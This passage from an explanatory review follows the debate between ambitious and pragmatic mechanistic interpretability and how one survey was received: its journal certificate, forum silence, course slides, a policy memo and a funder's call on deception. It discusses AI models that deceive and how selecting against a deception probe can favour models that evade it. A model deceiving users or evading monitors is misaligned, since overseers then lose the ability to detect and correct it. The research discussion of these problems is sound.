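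The comparison somewhat favors the new method, since Gao's team trained models to be interpretable and the earlier team had to take GPT-2 as it was. Gao acknowledges this, and also that neurons picked at random from his models are much less interpretable than those in the published circuits. He hopes that better tests could lead to a fully interpretable GPT-1, from which researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He says that full understanding might not be possible, but that the potential benefit makes it worth the risk.

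### What "full understanding" could mean

One commenter on Gao's post questioned the goal of full understanding. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, it seems unattainable, because a model contains more detail than anyone can remember. It might instead mean that the person could work out any answer given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires knowing the whole model. That leaves the goal of getting answers that are much more reliable than those of simpler methods. The commenter found even this hard in practice, since some components compensate when others are removed, and wondered why anyone would still call this goal ambitious.

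The same commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and thought the two sides might not differ much over what to do next. That may be the fairest reading of the dispute, because Nanda wants a portfolio of projects that could include Gao's proposals. They still disagree about how much of the field's effort should go to work that may not be useful for years.

Another commenter argued that simple tools are limited. Suppose a developer has a probe for deception and rejects every version of a model that sets it off. After enough rounds, the developer may be left with a version that deceives in a way the probe can't detect. Choosing among finished models in this way is less risky than training directly against the probe, but both favor models that hide deception. A detailed account of the mechanism might be harder to evade, and would let the developer correct the cause. These benefits depend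 on ambitious interpretability succeeding, and nobody has yet tested the argument at the scale of a leading model.

### Positions in 2026

The two sides still disagreed in mid-2026. The MATS page *Neel Nanda*, in a copy from June, describes Nanda as more pessimistic about ambitious work since mid-2024 and more optimistic about pragmatic approaches. His view is influential partly because he has supervised about 50 researchers through MATS, a training programme for AI safety. Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq pursued the ambitious approach and extended parameter decomposition to a small language model. Supporters of ambitious interpretability also held a workshop on what statistical physics could contribute to it.

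*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a new criticism of the pragmatic turn. It argues that a team can't really measure both understanding and practical results, because the practical measure displaces the other. Its example is tools that put a model's activations into words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given sentence, and the tool may invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. The paper concludes that researchers should commit to one aim, contrary to the survey's advice.

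### What each position predicts

None of these writers sets out a full list of results that would change their mind, but their positions imply different expectations.

| Position | What it leads us to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Tools that read internals detect most model problems by 2027, and work as a dependable scan between 2030 and 2035 | Such tools still miss many planted problems, or add little to tests of behaviour |
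| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Work on neurons and circuits keeps failing on large models and unusual inputs, while top-down methods improve | A circuit explains a large model well enough to predict a rare failure that top-down methods miss |
| *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* | Simple tools help on today's proxy tasks, and the gains carry over to more capable models | The gains disappear when developers change the models or how they train them |
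| *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* | Scores on the strictest tests rise above zero, and each model explained makes the next one easier | Years of work leave even very small models unexplained |

Researchers could check the last row fairly soon. *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted. If models this small remain unexplained for long, explaining GPT-1, which has over 100 million parameters, is a long way off.

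Some well-known results give little reason to prefer one position over the other. The probes in Gemini show that simple tools can be useful, which Gao doesn't deny. The poor results of sparse autoencoders are evidence against one way of dividing a network, and researchers who want full understanding can reply that they need a better one.

A more telling experiment would give several teams the same models and amount of time to look for hidden problems. One team could only test behaviour and read the chain of thought. Another could also use probes and steering, and a third could add circuits and weight decompositions. If the first team found as much as the others, Krishnan's objection would look strong. If probes helped but circuits added nothing, the pragmatic position would gain support. If the third team found serious problems that the others missed, the ambitious position would gain support.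 A poor result for the third team in 2027 would count against Amodei's forecast more than Gao's bet, since one of Gao's supporters asks only that a research programme could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI.

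## How was the survey itself received?

Researchers published few comments on the survey itself, though they argued at length in 2025 about where the field should go. The most formal verdict came from the journal that published it, Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR).

### A certificate from the journal

TMLR (2025) announced in its digest for 21 September that it had accepted the survey and given it a "Survey Certification". According to TMLR's *Accepted papers*, editors can award this to a paper that meets the normal criteria and is also an "exceptionally thorough or insightful" survey of its topic. Not every survey gets one. In August 2026, for example, TMLR published a survey on linear attention with the certificate and one on discrete diffusion models without it. The journal's highest award is "Outstanding", which it considers equivalent to a best-paper award at a top conference.

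The certificate is good evidence that the editors thought the survey covered its subject well. It is much weaker evidence for any single claim in the survey, such as that sparsity is a poor proxy for interpretability, because a thorough survey can still be wrong on a particular point.

The paper's first page links to its record on OpenReview, the site where TMLR runs its reviews. The digest gives only the outcome, so it doesn't show which changes in the journal version came from reviewers, and guessing from the changes would be unreliable. The new paragraph on whether complete reverse engineering is possible might respond to a reviewer's comment, but Sharkey and colleagues also had eight months to reconsider, and some of the additions cover work that came out after the preprint.

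### Silence on the forums

Sharkey announced the survey on 29 January 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post their work. By June, the announcement had 68 points from readers' votes and no comments. The table compares it with some other posts that Sharkey wrote or co-wrote there.

| Post | Date | Reading time | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the survey | January 2025 | 1 minute | 68 | 0 |
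| Attribution-based parameter decomposition | January 2025 | 4 minutes | 107 | 21 |
| Apollo Research's list of project ideas | July 2024 | 18 minutes | 121 | 18 |
| Apollo Research's one-year update | May 2024 | 7 minutes | 93 | 0 |
| A research agenda called "Sparsify" | April 2024 | 22 minutes | 96 | 23 |
| A technical note on bilinear layers | May 2023 | 1 minute | 59 | 0 |

The survey's score was fairly ordinary for Sharkey, whose 20 listed posts had a median score of 77. It had no comments, which was less common, though three of the other posts also had none.

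The format may explain much of this. The announcement, *Paper: Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consists of a one-sentence summary, the notice about individual authors' views, the abstract, a list of contents and a link, whereas the research agenda set out its argument in the post itself. Anyone who wanted to object to the survey first had to read a long paper, and would then have been arguing with a synthesis that no single author had fully endorsed.

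On Hugging Face, a site where people share models and comment on papers, the only comment on the page for the survey by Sharkey and colleagues in March 2026 came from a bot that recommends similar papers. The bot's first recommendation was the paper on attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Sharkey also co-wrote. Researchers may have discussed the survey in meetings or private chats, which leave no public record.

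### A course and a policy memo

In spring 2025, students in at least one university course presented the survey to their class section by section. Nguyen, in *Model Interpretibility for FM* ("FM" presumably stands for foundation models), covered the introduction and the first two steps of reverse engineering, and Zeqiang Ning continued with validation, probes and circuit discovery. Their slides mostly summarize the survey without disputing it. Nguyen calls sparse dictionary learning the leading unsupervised method but says it has substantial practical and conceptual problems. Ning devotes a slide to the weaknesses of circuit discovery.

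Ning explains probes with the example of a classifier that recognises cats. A researcher could train a probe to detect ears, then erase the ears from a picture and check whether the classifier still answers "cat". If it does, Ning says, this suggests that the model doesn't rely on ears. The example conveys the survey's distinction between information that is present and information that the model uses, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a classifier that uses both ears and whiskers might still recognise the cat from its whiskers.

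After the survey gave the class an overview, another student, Wenhao Xu, presented a research paper that tries to fix one of the methods the survey describes. Many automated searches for circuits add up a connection's effects over all the positions in a text. If a connection raises the right answer's score by 3 at one word and lowers it by 3 at another, the total is zero and the search may discard it. A connection that adds only 0.1 at each of 50 words totals 5 and looks important.

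The Federation of American Scientists also cites the survey in its policy memo urging federal agencies to favour interpretable AI. The memo cites it as background, together with a 2024 work by Nanda, for a definition of interpretability as explaining in human terms "why AI systems do what they do". The survey's own definition is stricter, since it requires people to be able to use their knowledge of a model's mechanisms.

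The memo's next sentence cites Amodei and compares interpretability to an MRI. Amodei was describing a scan he hoped for in the future, while the federation writes more loosely that interpretability "attempts to provide" an understandable image of a system's hidden processes. Policymakers would not learn from this passage alone that most of the survey is about what researchers cannot yet do.

### What its funder paid for next

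Schmidt Sciences paid for the survey, so its later grants may show the survey's influence. In 2026 it invited proposals for a pilot programme in interpretability. UCSC's *Open call* (2026), a notice to scientists at the University of California, Santa Cruz, shows that the call was circulating by March. Projects could receive between $300,000 and $1 million over one to three years, and Schmidt Sciences said it might invest much more if it saw signs of meaningful progress.

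The call is about deception by language models. The table compares it with problems and uses that the survey discusses.

| Topic in the survey | Treatment in the 2026 call |
|---|---|
| Comparison with methods that don't use a model's internals | Central: tools should outperform baselines that have no access to the weights |
| Monitoring | Included, for deceptive behaviour |
| Steering | Included, to make models more truthful |
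| Better ways to decompose a network | Excluded without a clear application to deception |
| General auditing | Excluded unless the project also assesses its effect on work against deception |
| Predicting how models will generalise | Excluded on the same terms |
| Extracting knowledge from models | Excluded on the same terms |

The call is much narrower than the survey. It would require a team that followed the survey's advice and found a better way to split up a model's weights to also show that the method helped with deception. The call also excludes general auditing, which is more surprising because the survey described auditing as one of the field's most promising uses.

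Some of the topics excluded from the interpretability call may fit within Schmidt Sciences' wider agenda for 2026, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*. The first aim of the accompanying request for proposals is to characterise and forecast misalignment in leading AI systems. The interpretability call's narrow scope therefore doesn't show that the funder rejected the survey's other priorities.

The two documents also differ on baselines. The survey replies to critics that an interpretability method need not beat every alternative to be worth developing. Schmidt Sciences wants methods that do beat the alternatives, as proof that researchers can benefit from understanding a model's internals. But it also welcomes negative results, including evidence that ordinary finetuning consistently works better than steering methods inspired by interpretability.

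Even this practical programme depends on solving a methodological problem from the survey. The call defines deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true, or as the best action. Suppose a model tells a user that a medicine is safe, although its activations represent the medicine as dangerous. To detect this, researchers need a probe that tracks what the model represents as true. A probe trained on true and false statements might instead track what most people believe, and it would then be wrong whenever the model's representation differs from popular opinion. Researchers would have to validate the probe before using its readings as evidence of deception.

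The call's text doesn't name the survey. The call's numbered references support particular claims about deception, probes and steering, such as the claim that supervised probing is currently the best way to detect deceptive behaviour. The funder's staff knew the survey's arguments and may well have drawn on them. But researchers had been asking for fair comparisons with other methods since at least 2023, so the overlap between the two documents is weak evidence that the survey influenced the call.

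### Influence and coincidence

Several later developments are consistent with the survey, but in most cases there is a better explanation than its influence. The clearest example is parameter decomposition, which Sharkey posted about on 25 January 2025, two days before the preprint came out. The survey can't have inspired work that was already finished. More likely, its authors brought their own research direction into the survey.

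Parts of the survey's criticism of sparse dictionaries had also appeared earlier. In August 2024, Sharkey and others posted about using description length to judge sparse autoencoders, and about latents that break down into smaller parts. A researcher who later made either point could have taken it from those posts, or from the papers behind them, without reading the survey.

Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority two months after the preprint, mainly because of its own experiments and other groups' results. A month later, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released a benchmark that supplied something the survey had asked for. But Geiger also co-wrote the survey, and a benchmark of that size probably took months to prepare. In both cases, the overlap in authors and the close dates make it more plausible that the survey recorded opinions already common in the field than that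 it changed them.

Direct criticism of the survey's scope, authorship or omissions is hard to find. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott attacked the search for neurons and circuits, but they were addressing the field's record and Amodei's optimism. The survey may have drawn little criticism because many of the people best placed to criticise it had helped write it. It also includes several of the strongest objections to the field, among them Krishnan's argument that interpretability may be the wrong goal. Critics may have seen little need to repeat objections the survey already included, so their silence shouldn't count as agreement with its answers.
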